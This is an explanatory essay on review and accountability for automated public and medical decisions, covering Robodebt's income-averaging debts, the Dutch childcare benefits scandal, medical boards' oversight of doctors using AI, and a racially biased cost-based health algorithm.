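Scaling the duties to the impact makes more sense than requiring the same human check everywhere, because it leaves staff more time for decisions that can ruin someone's life. The directive therefore relies most on human judgment where a missed error does the most damage, but a person who signs off a level IV decision can defer to the software like any other reviewer. The peer review is probably the more valuable safeguard, since outside experts who had examined Idaho's data could have found the missing records before anyone lost a budget. However, departments answer the assessment questions themselves, and one that underestimates its system's impact faces lighter duties. The directive also binds only federal bodies. Canada's provinces run home care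 and most welfare payments, so an algorithm like the one that cut Tammy Dobbs's hours would fall outside it.

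## Why did review bodies fail to stop Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that used an unlawful formula to claim money back from people on benefits. Throughout the scheme, people who thought a benefit decision was wrong could ask a tribunal to remake it, complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates public bodies, or ask the Federal Court whether it was lawful. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million.

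A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It found that officials had hidden that the scheme had no legal basis and that no outside check had hindered it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### How averaging created false debts

Benefits for students and unemployed people in Australia depend on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office usually has only the total an employer paid someone over a longer period. Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

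Suppose a student works from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. In January she stops work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year. To keep the numbers simple, say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 in that fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so A$600 a fortnight is the correct payment.

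The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income, her benefit should have been A$300 a fortnight lower. Over 13 fortnights the software calculates an overpayment of A$3,900, and a 10% "recovery fee" raises the debt to A$4,290, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but she was not on a benefit then, so the two errors do not cancel out.

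The example assumes that the employer gave the whole year as her period of employment. If it had given July to December, the software would often have spread her wages over only those months, and there would have been no false debt. So the result could depend on how carefully an employer had filled in a form years earlier.

In *Robo-Debt Illegality*, Carney (2018) compared averaging to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the year's total by 26. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but Carney cites departmental data showing that fewer than one in ten people on these benefits had stable incomes. The department's analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

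Before Robodebt, staff seldom averaged people's income, and when they did, the person had usually agreed that the average reflected their real pay. If tax records and reported income did not match, a compliance officer checked the file and could require the employer to supply details. According to Carney, only 7% of these discrepancies led to a debt. Robodebt dropped that investigation and sent people a figure they had to disprove, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. If they did not reply or could not explain the difference, the scheme averaged their income. At its peak it raised 20,000 debts a week, up from the 20,000 a year that staff had once raised.

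### Warnings inside the government

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, devised Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt based on averaged income might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015, a Social Services official strongly advised a deputy secretary against the plan.

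Human Services officials responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Ministers approved this version, which did not mention that the scheme relied on averaging or that lawyers had objected.

In a pilot that followed, about 60% of people did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. In extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission reasoned that about 60% of the planned cases could therefore end in debts based on averaged income, which would probably be inaccurate. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of Human Services, but a manager stopped it from going to her.

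Front-line staff noticed the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, an internal help desk and two more senior managers that the process did not find the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head did not engage with her concerns. That month another Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system double-counted income when it failed to identify employers correctly, and that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already supplied. Within 15 minutes the minister dictated a reply that did not mention incorrect debts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that some public servants felt silenced after raising concerns and left the service.

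The criticism led the minister to put a person back into the process. From early 2017, staff had to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but over the next three financial years between 52% and 66% of debts still relied on averaging. Staff checked whether they should resort to averaging under the department's policy. Because that policy was unlawful, even careful checks could not have made those debts lawful.

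### Internal review and the tribunal

Before going to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed the merits of federal decisions, people had to ask the department to reconsider, which could take two rounds. An internal review officer who followed departmental policy would probably have found nothing wrong, since the policy allowed averaging as a "last resort". Carney lists the internal review requirement among the reasons why only about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Many people who received a letter paid because they assumed that Centrelink must be right.

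The tribunal usually worked for people who persisted. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who then led the tribunal, reports that its first tier made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging. A minister told Parliament that there had been at least 424 decisions against averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Kyrou reports that about 114 other decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. These carry less weight, because the Royal Commission found that they were made without considering the legal provisions relevant to whether averaging was lawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

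Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal part-time for almost 40 years, gave the most thorough reasoning. In March 2017 he asked the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department sent nobody, and its written submissions ignored two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He made four more rulings against Robodebt that year.

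The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where both sides appear and the tribunal usually publishes its decisions, but its lawyers concluded that Carney had made no error to appeal against. Even so, the department accepted the result only in the cases it lost and kept using averaging for everyone else, arguing that not every tribunal member agreed with him. In later cases, it did not tell the tribunal about his ruling, although government bodies in litigation are supposed to disclose such rulings.

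First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so a person fighting a Robodebt in 2018 had no way of knowing that hundreds of others had won. Kyrou reports that an internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal one case, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme.

This strategy was cheap, even for a department under pressure to produce savings. The A$1.751 billion that the government repaid or wrote off averages about A$2,200 per debt. If each of the 431 adverse decisions had cancelled a debt of that size, the total loss would have been, by a rough estimate, A$950,000, or less than 0.06% of the money at stake.

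The government did not reappoint Carney when his term ended in September 2017. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said there was not enough evidence to infer that it was trying to avoid scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times he was pleased in the end, because he could criticise the scheme publicly some months sooner. But tribunal members who depend on the government for reappointment have reason to worry about ruling against it, even if no one means to punish them.

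### The Ombudsman's investigation

Unlike the tribunal, the Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme and publish the results. It opened an investigation in early 2017, at the height of press criticism. On 16 January its staff met Social Services officials, who did not mention the 2014 legal advice.

Social Services then asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for a new opinion, which supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. When the Ombudsman's office asked in February for the scheme's legal basis, Social Services sent the new opinion and withheld the old one. But Human Services had separately handed over a 2015 document that mentioned a need for legislation, and the office asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and reconciled them by falsely saying that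 Human Services had adjusted the process to meet the earlier concerns.

The Ombudsman therefore had the 2014 advice for more than a month before publishing a report in April 2017. Two opinions from the same department conflicted, so asking an independent lawyer would have been an obvious next step. The Ombudsman instead gave substantial weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme complied with the law. Carney wrote a year later that failing to press the legal question was "an unforgivable mistake". He did not know then how far officials had misled the investigators. Their deception excuses much of the failure, but it does not explain why the office relied on the word of a department it was investigating.

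The report made matters worse, because both departments then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. In early 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. The new head of Human Services objected that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that the section could influence a pending court case. The Ombudsman removed the section in March. Two weeks later government lawyers advised the department that the woman bringing the case had good prospects of winning, but the department did not correct what it had told the Ombudsman.

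### Government lawyers and the Federal Court

Lawyers inside the government repeatedly reached the right conclusion, but this had no effect on the scheme. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, had pushed for outside advice after an article by Carney strengthened her doubts. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the draft finalised, and the official responsible did not pass it to the minister or the head of the department. Departments commonly left advice in draft, which allowed them to hold an unwelcome opinion for over a year without acting on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

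The in-house lawyers were in a difficult position because they advised their own superiors. The Royal Commission concluded that the chief counsel at Human Services did not recommend independent advice because she knew senior executives did not want it.

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission found that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging, and the government took similar steps when Deanna Amato sued in June. But the Masterton case forced the department to ask government lawyers about its chances of winning, and they suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. Briefing him took five months. In his opinion of 24 September 2019, he found that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The responsible minister learned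 of the opinion on 29 October, and on 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely by averaging.

The Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid later that month, with the government's consent. The government never defended averaging at a trial, although the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes the declaration as the court finding the scheme unlawful. A class action had begun on the day of the minister's announcement, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

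It took about four years for anyone to bring a test case against Robodebt to court, partly because few people who went to the tribunal lost. As Carney explained, courts generally expect people to use up their other remedies first. Those who won at the tribunal then had nothing left to take to court. Welfare rights groups knew the law well enough to find a test case, but they also had to consider the government funding that paid for their other work.

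### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission named six people in a sealed chapter and referred them to the federal National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

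The commission cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017. The Royal Commission, however, had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet submission was misleading and stayed silent. It had also concluded that Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet, while the later finding against him concerns only his dealings with the other department.

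Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings. The commission made those findings on the balance of probabilities, and the key admissions to its investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission, which ended in 2024, found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them.

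These findings came seven to eleven years after the conduct, so an official deciding in 2017 whether to send the Ombudsman an awkward document would have had little reason to fear them. In terms of the earlier model of a reviewer's incentives, the official was unlikely to be caught and any penalty was distant, but a minister's displeasure was immediate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the courts were part of the problem. Working parents there receive an allowance for most of their childcare costs and pay the rest themselves. For years, the tax authority demanded the entire allowance back if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share.

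Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers five-sixths of that (€10,000), and the parent can document only €11,500 in payments. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep five-sixths of €11,500, or €9,583, and repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000, 24 times as much. Tens of thousands of parents received repayment demands, and many fell deeply into debt.

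From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score applications, and staff checked those with high scores by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. The model did not set the repayments, though, and many families came under suspicion instead because a fraud team investigated entire childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects, often without evidence against the individual parent.

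One such investigation affected about 300 families who used the same agency. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority's benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards them and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

When Dutch parents appealed, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the law required the tax authority to demand repayment of the full amount. In October 2019 it reversed this position and ruled that the authority could consider proportionality. Parliament had not changed the rule in the meantime, so the judges could have read the law that way earlier. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry criticised the courts, ministers, officials and parliament itself, and the government resigned the following month.

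Review failed in Australia because the department ignored a tribunal that mostly got the law right. It failed in the Netherlands because the court upheld a ruinous rule and the tax authority followed its rulings. A legal duty to apply tribunal decisions to everyone would probably have ended Robodebt in 2017, but the same duty in the Netherlands would not have helped parents until the court changed its position.

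| Source of the failure | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Multiplied the number of debts and sometimes counted the same income twice | Directed checks at people partly by nationality, but did not set repayments |
| Law | Required actual fortnightly income, so it favoured claimants | The authority and the highest court read it as requiring full repayment |
| Policy | Put savings first and made people disprove their debts | Treated small gaps in the paperwork as grounds for reclaiming everything |
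| People | Officials hid legal advice and did not act on rulings | Managers set aside an internal legal warning |

Blaming the algorithm is therefore misleading in both cases. In Australia, Human Services began raising averaged debts through a largely manual process in July 2015, a year before the online system was fully running, and those debts had the same legal flaw. The software increased the number of debts and removed the staff member who might have telephoned an employer. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the software as a system of fixed business rules that could not depart from specific, defined actions. The Netherlands used a more complex learning model, but the simpler Australian software may have caused a larger share of the harm in its own country.

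### What institutional backing requires

Carney, Taylor, Lumley and Palmen had the ability and motivation that many reviewers lack. They all recognised that something was wrong and told someone who could have acted on it, but no institution was obliged to respond.

Australia has since changed several of the rules that made review bodies' warnings easy to ignore. In 2024, the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its president must publish any decision that involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy, so a department can no longer count on a ruling like Carney's staying private. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems that arise in its cases.

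A new Guidance and Appeals Panel, made up of senior members, can decide cases that raise wider issues. Other members generally have to take its decisions into account in similar cases. Kyrou believes the tribunal would have dealt with Robodebt by March 2017 under these rules. That is plausible, but March 2017 was almost two years after the first averaged debts. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle.

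Agencies' duty to act on a ruling remains the weakest part of the system. Panel decisions do not bind the tribunal the way court decisions do. Kyrou thinks an agency that does not appeal would in effect have to comply, but that depends on claimants continuing to bring cases. The Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, has been re-established. When Carney wrote, it was preparing a statement on how agencies should implement rulings.

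A government can also respond to an adverse ruling by changing the law retrospectively. From 2004 to 2020, Centrelink misallocated wages earned across two benefit periods, an error separate from Robodebt. After the courts confirmed that the practice was unlawful, Parliament validated it and offered those affected up to A$600 each. The government had a practical excuse, because most payslips did not show daily earnings and Centrelink therefore could not recalculate the payments. Some people will still have received less than they lost.

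A 2025 act requires public servants to deal honestly with the Ombudsman and assist its investigations, and it expands the office's access to agency records. A junior official who is told to withhold a document can cite that duty. The duty is less help to someone in Taylor's position, who had no investigator to assist and wanted her managers to listen.

Independence is harder to legislate for. Tribunal members still serve fixed terms. The Royal Commission recommended that the government's central legal office sit on the panel that appoints chief counsel in these departments, which might make those lawyers less dependent on the executives they advise. But the Dutch judges were independent of the tax authority and still upheld its rule for years. Independence protects people only when reviewers are also willing to question a harsh reading of the law.

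The two Robodebt recommendations that deal directly with automation have made the least progress. The first was for a consistent legal framework, with the rules inside government software open to expert scrutiny, and the second was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney reports that by early 2026 the government had consulted on the first but proposed no legislation, and that its consultation paper had left out the second. The formula that assigns unemployed people to different levels of employment support was still secret.

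### Carney's case for measures outside the courts

Carney argues that Australia has rebuilt the routes for individual complaints to a high standard but still lacks a remedy for errors that affect everyone at once. He considers the tribunal wholly inadequate for correcting such errors. A problem reaches the tribunal only if enough people bring it there, and automated systems can produce thousands of wrong decisions before the first hearing.

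His main current example is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which suspends unemployed people's payments when they fail to meet requirements such as attending appointments. Parliament had turned an automatic penalty into a decision that depends on the person's circumstances, but nobody reprogrammed the system to match. The Ombudsman found in August 2025 that officials were running the framework contrary to law. In one quarter, 194,670 people had their payments suspended. Most got the money back later, but even a short gap can leave someone on a benefit unable to buy food or pay rent. The suspensions often come from private employment companies, and the tribunal cannot review many of the decisions that feed into a penalty.

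The Ombudsman found this fault and said so publicly, an improvement on 2017. Carney is still pessimistic about what will follow, because the department in charge of the framework did not accept that it needed serious reform, and the government cannot simply switch off a system built into long-term contracts.

He concludes that measures outside the courts may address systemic injustice better than more litigation. He suggests changing the culture of departments, preventing breaches instead of punishing them, and involving companies and community groups in shared oversight, which scholars call network governance. He admits that this last idea is "a trifle woolly". He also cites research by Jacob Priergaard, who contrasts Dutch remorse and determination to reform with Australia's weaker response. Part of the reason may be that the Dutch scandal affected families across society, while Robodebt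 mostly affected unemployed people, whom politicians and the press had long portrayed as cheats, although Dutch families with low incomes or a migrant background also suffered disproportionately.

Robodebt's history gives Carney's argument mixed support. Public criticism in early 2017 won a pause and a manual check within weeks, faster than anything the legal system managed. But averaging survived that criticism and hundreds of tribunal decisions, and ended only after two women had gone to court and the government's lawyers told it that it would lose. The threat of a public judgment worked where persuasion had failed, but it depended on someone being willing to sue, and it came four years and hundreds of thousands of debts into the scheme. An auditor of the kind the Royal Commission recommended could have acted without waiting for a claimant, starting with the department's own 2014 comparison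 of averaged and hand-calculated debts.

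## What does medical ethics require of doctors who use automated advice, and who enforces it?

Hospitals, insurers and legislators often make a doctor the last check on a computer's advice. They do so because doctors train for years to reach their own conclusions, owe their first duty to the patient whatever their employer wants, and hold licences from an outside authority that can revoke them. By contrast, Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her managers about Robodebt, worked for the department she was criticising and owed her duties to it.

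The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest association of doctors in the United States, and its principles of ethics put patients "first and foremost". Under the AMA code, an employed doctor who supervises other clinicians must act in the patient's interest even if that sets her against her employer. But the association describes its principles as "not laws, but standards of conduct", and it cannot stop anyone from practising. State medical boards hold that power. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) writes the standards and investigates doctors who may have breached them.

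### What the codes ask of a doctor who gets automated advice

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the association of American medical boards, has published some of the most detailed guidance. Under its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to explain why. If she can't, she may have fallen below the standard of care (the care a competent doctor would have given), even if the patient recovers. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should record her reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient comes to harm. FSMB therefore expects doctors to have reasons whether they follow or reject a recommendation, whereas Home Office officials have to explain only their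 rejections.

This is harder when nobody can follow how a tool works. FSMB does not want boards to forbid such tools, but it expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and to explain why acting on it meets the standard of care. A clever doctor can do that afterwards for almost any recommendation. A board can judge from her explanation whether the treatment was defensible, but not whether she thought about it before acting.

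The AMA treats software as one of several pressures on a doctor's judgment, alongside financial incentives and insurers' lists of approved drugs. The AMA's *11.2.1 Professionalism in Health Care Systems* (2022) makes doctors in leadership positions responsible for ensuring that independent testers have validated AI tools on similar patients. These leaders must also give other doctors a real way to appeal and advocate for patients. In November 2024, the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* confirmed that the AMA had no separate ethical guidance for AI and that its ordinary code applied.

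The AMA went further in June 2026. Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that its delegates want autonomous tools to work only under the direction of the treating physician. They also want health plans to disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool behind a refusal, and to have such tools audited at least once a year. These are positions for the AMA to argue before legislators, and they do not yet bind insurers.

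The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, has the strictest position on who decides. WMA (2025) calls for a licensed physician to review every AI output before it affects a patient's care, and says final responsibility "must always lie with the physician". It also wants developers, hospitals and doctors to share legal liability in proportion to their roles. These aims are in tension, because a doctor who makes the final decision on every output is the obvious person to sue over it.

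In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* divides responsibility more clearly. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they make with a tool, and the people who built, tested and updated it remain responsible for that work. Doctors must also report incidents in which software put, or could have put, someone at risk, and should raise concerns if a system they are told to use may harm patients. The duty to report may do more good than the duty to check, because overriding a bad recommendation helps one patient, while reporting it can lead to a fix that helps other patients too.

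### From complaint to sanction

A medical board rarely learns of a bad decision unless someone complains. The Arizona Court of Appeals' ruling in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997) shows what can follow a complaint. In December 1992 John Murphy, medical director of the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to authorise gallbladder surgery that a patient's surgeon and referring doctor had both recommended. Her blood tests were normal, an ultrasound showed no stones, and earlier doctors had attributed similar complaints to an irritable colon. Murphy offered to pay for a third specialist's opinion, but the patient and surgeon declined. The surgeon operated anyway, laboratory tests on the tissue supported the decision to operate, and Blue Cross paid.

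The surgeon complained to the state board that Murphy had been unprofessional and incompetent. The board sent Murphy the complaint in February 1993 and asked him to respond. It discussed the case that October without reaching a conclusion, and later demanded the insurer's documents on twenty other refusals. In July 1994 it voted to send him a "letter of concern" about an inappropriate medical decision that could have caused harm.

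A letter of concern was the mildest action the board could take short of dismissing the matter. It was advisory and did not count as discipline, but it was public and the board could use it in later proceedings. The board could also have issued a reprimand or, in a serious enough case, acted against Murphy's licence. Murphy and Blue Cross sued to stop the letter. The matter took five years to settle, ending in January 1998, and much of that time was spent on a dispute about the board's powers.

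Regulators have handled few complaints about AI. The GMC received eight in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a British journal for health service managers. It closed six of the 2025 complaints after an initial screening and investigated two, one of which was still open in July. The nursing regulator had received five referrals and opened a full investigation into one. HSJ reported no sanctions, and no American medical board seems to have publicly disciplined a doctor for relying on an algorithm.

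Some disciplinary cases involving AI may be recorded under older categories. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), inadequate record-keeping was the basis for 6% of American boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, and a doctor who signs an inaccurate note written by software could face that charge without anyone counting it as an AI case. A more likely reason for the low number of AI cases is that patients cannot tell when a doctor has simply deferred to a computer. The FSMB tells doctors to disclose when and how they use AI, but this doesn't tell patients how closely the doctor checked the software's output.

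The earlier model of a reviewer's incentives shows why an unlikely penalty has little effect, even when it is severe. Suppose that a doctor would give up 10,000 hours of her time to keep her licence, and that a missed error has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to its loss. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the threat justifies 0.05 × 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.005 hours of checking per case, or 18 seconds. A doctor who checks for longer does so because she cares about the patient or because she fears something more likely, such as a lawsuit.

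In a malpractice suit, the patient has to show that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and harmed her as a result. A doctor cannot safely rely on an insurer's refusal as a defence. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon asked California's Medicaid programme for eight more days in hospital for his patient. It approved four, and he discharged her without appealing. She later lost her leg. She sued only the state, and the appeals court found it not liable. It reasoned that a doctor who complies "without protest" against his own medical judgment remains responsible. It is less clear how hard he has to protest. The American Association for Physician Leadership lists the duty to pursue appeals among the "problematic and unsettled questions" that utilization review raises for doctors.

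Suing the insurer's doctor is usually harder, because he has never treated the patient and may owe her no duty under malpractice law. People insured through a private employer face another obstacle, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that federal law on employee benefits displaces state-law suits over such coverage decisions. A licensing board may then be the only body that can examine the reviewing doctor's personal conduct, if it has authority over him.

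### Does an insurer's medical director practise medicine?

Murphy argued that the board had no such authority. He said that he treated nobody and that his refusals decided only what Blue Cross would pay for. The Arizona Court of Appeals rejected this argument because he had assessed the patient's records and replaced two doctors' judgment with his own. To find surgery "not medically necessary", he had to decide whether it suited her symptoms and met the standards of good medical practice in Arizona. The court accepted that this was not the "traditional practice of medicine", but held that the board could review his conduct to the extent that he made medical decisions.

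Insurers warned that every disappointed patient would now complain to the board. The board replied that patients often go without treatment their insurer has refused to cover. Both claims are plausible, and the judges left the choice between them to the legislature. They observed that the state's insurance regulator could give relief only if an insurer failed to pay often enough to indicate a general business practice, so it could not help a patient with a single complaint. This division of labour is poorly suited to software errors, because the medical board can hear that complaint but looks at individual doctors, while the insurance regulator is better placed to see a pattern of errors.

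Another court ruled for the doctor on a similar question in the same year. In *Morris v. District of Columbia Board of Medicine*, the doctor was a medical director who built networks of doctors and managed claims after treatment, but did not decide in advance what care to cover. The court held that he was not practising medicine. It reasoned that if merely influencing other people's treatment counted, much of the ordinary business of health insurance would become medical practice.

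The two rulings are compatible if the test is what the doctor does, not his job title. The AMA's ethics council took that view in a 1999 report, reprinted with the AMA's *10.1.1 Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022). The council argued that a doctor who decides whether care is necessary for a particular patient uses medical knowledge, so he keeps a doctor's obligations. He must put patients' interests above his own pay and his employer's profit. But the council also allowed him to apply the plan's limits, because money spent on one patient may reduce the care available to others. An insurer can usually describe a refusal that way, so the duty is hard to enforce except against a doctor who ignores the records or treats similar patients differently.

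Missouri later followed Arizona. Richard Fallon, a medical director for Prudential Health Care, refused to explain a denial to the state board because he said he was not practising medicine. Medical Economics reported that Prudential also argued that utilization review was a matter for the state's insurance department. The board won the right to investigate in the Missouri Supreme Court case *State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts v. Fallon* (2001).

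Each state defines the practice of medicine for itself, so there is still no national definition. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has long recommended one that includes decisions on medical necessity. In May 2026 it also urged states to require doctors who make these decisions to be licensed where the patient lives and to practise in the same or a similar specialty, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. States do not have to follow these recommendations. As introduced, a 2025 Texas bill placed utilization review under the direction of a doctor licensed in Texas and provided for inquiries by the Texas Medical Board.

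None of these courts dealt with a refusal produced by software. Murphy read the records and telephoned the patient's doctors before he refused. A medical director who signs a batch of refusals produced by software might argue that he made no medical decision. The Australian tax office argued much the same about a letter it sent to Joseph Pintarich without anyone there reading it first. A board ought to reject that argument, because certifying that care is unnecessary without considering the patient's case is worse than considering it badly. But if an insurer lets software refuse claims without a doctor's signature, the board has no licensed doctor to investigate.

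### Duties that need no new law

The strongest reason to rely on professional ethics is that it already applies. The Arizona board investigated Murphy under its general power over incompetent and unprofessional doctors, so it did not need a new law on insurers' reviews. Some of the AI Act's duties on medical devices will not apply in European hospitals until August 2028, but doctors there already owe their patients the same care whether or not they use an automated tool.

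Ethical duties also cover decisions that the law often misses. They apply to decision support, most of which falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and to doctors at private companies, which the constitutional right to due process does not bind. They can also cover uses that no legislator foresaw. FSMB argues that rules for specific applications will fail because the technology changes faster than regulators can write them. Doctors have also adopted AI faster than most legislatures could have written detailed rules for all its uses. HCN reports that 81% of doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

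But speed and breadth matter little if doctors cannot carry out the duty. FSMB acknowledges that boards have authority over doctors who use a tool but not over the tool itself. It wants hospitals and insurers to give doctors training and reports on how well each tool performs, but the boards have no general power to make them do so. Payne (2024) points out in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that the guidance holds a doctor responsible even if her employer supplied the software.

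According to *Advancing Medical Regulation*, 74% of American doctors are now employees. A hospital can set a patient quota that leaves no time to question an automated recommendation, and a doctor who objects may risk her job. FSMB's 2026 report, as summarised by Hooper Lundy, treats such quotas as evidence of improper interference if they prevent adequate care. It also condemns contracts that stop doctors from reporting concerns, and retaliation against doctors who act for their patients.

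The report recommends enforcement against the organisations and people who impose these conditions, instead of putting all or most of the blame on employed doctors. That would answer much of the complaint that oversight makes the nearest human take the blame for a system's failures. The recommendation is aimed at states that restrict corporate control of medical practice, where boards would need help from attorneys general and insurance regulators to carry it out.

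A licence offers even less protection when no doctor takes part. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Before the pilot began, campaigners warned in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) that arrangements of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous", and asked whether such systems were practising medicine without authorisation.

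State medical boards have not yet agreed on an answer. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) reports that the FSMB set up a group in May to draft recommendations, with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The AMA is separately studying whether states could license such systems. A regulator could then suspend a system's licence, but because software has no career at stake, the penalty would have to fall on the company that owns it.

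### The algorithm that measured need by cost

Even a doctor with time, independence and a strong conscience can miss an error that shows up only across thousands of patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports such an error in software that American health systems used to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra help, including more nursing support and easier access to appointments. At the hospital studied, the software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider them for it.

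The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but they trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost. Using cost seems reasonable because sick people use more care, but it led the software to underestimate Black patients' needs. Their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care.

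Suppose two women have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost $12,000 next year. The other misses appointments because she cannot easily take time off work, and her care will cost $10,200. If the software predicts both figures perfectly, it gives the second woman a lower score, although she is just as ill and may need the programme more. Her doctor cannot detect this by comparing the score with the later cost of her care, because the software predicted that cost correctly. Her medical record may also seem to support the score, since a patient who gets less care has fewer tests and diagnoses on file.

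The researchers found the bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Giving equally ill patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No doctor could have made that comparison from her own patients. If she had 1,000 and they resembled the hospital's, about 30 would be in the top 3%, and five of those would be Black. A difference of one illness between groups of five and 25 would look like chance. The researchers had records for almost 50,000 patients. They also checked which patients joined the programme, and found that doctors' decisions had corrected only a small part of the bias.

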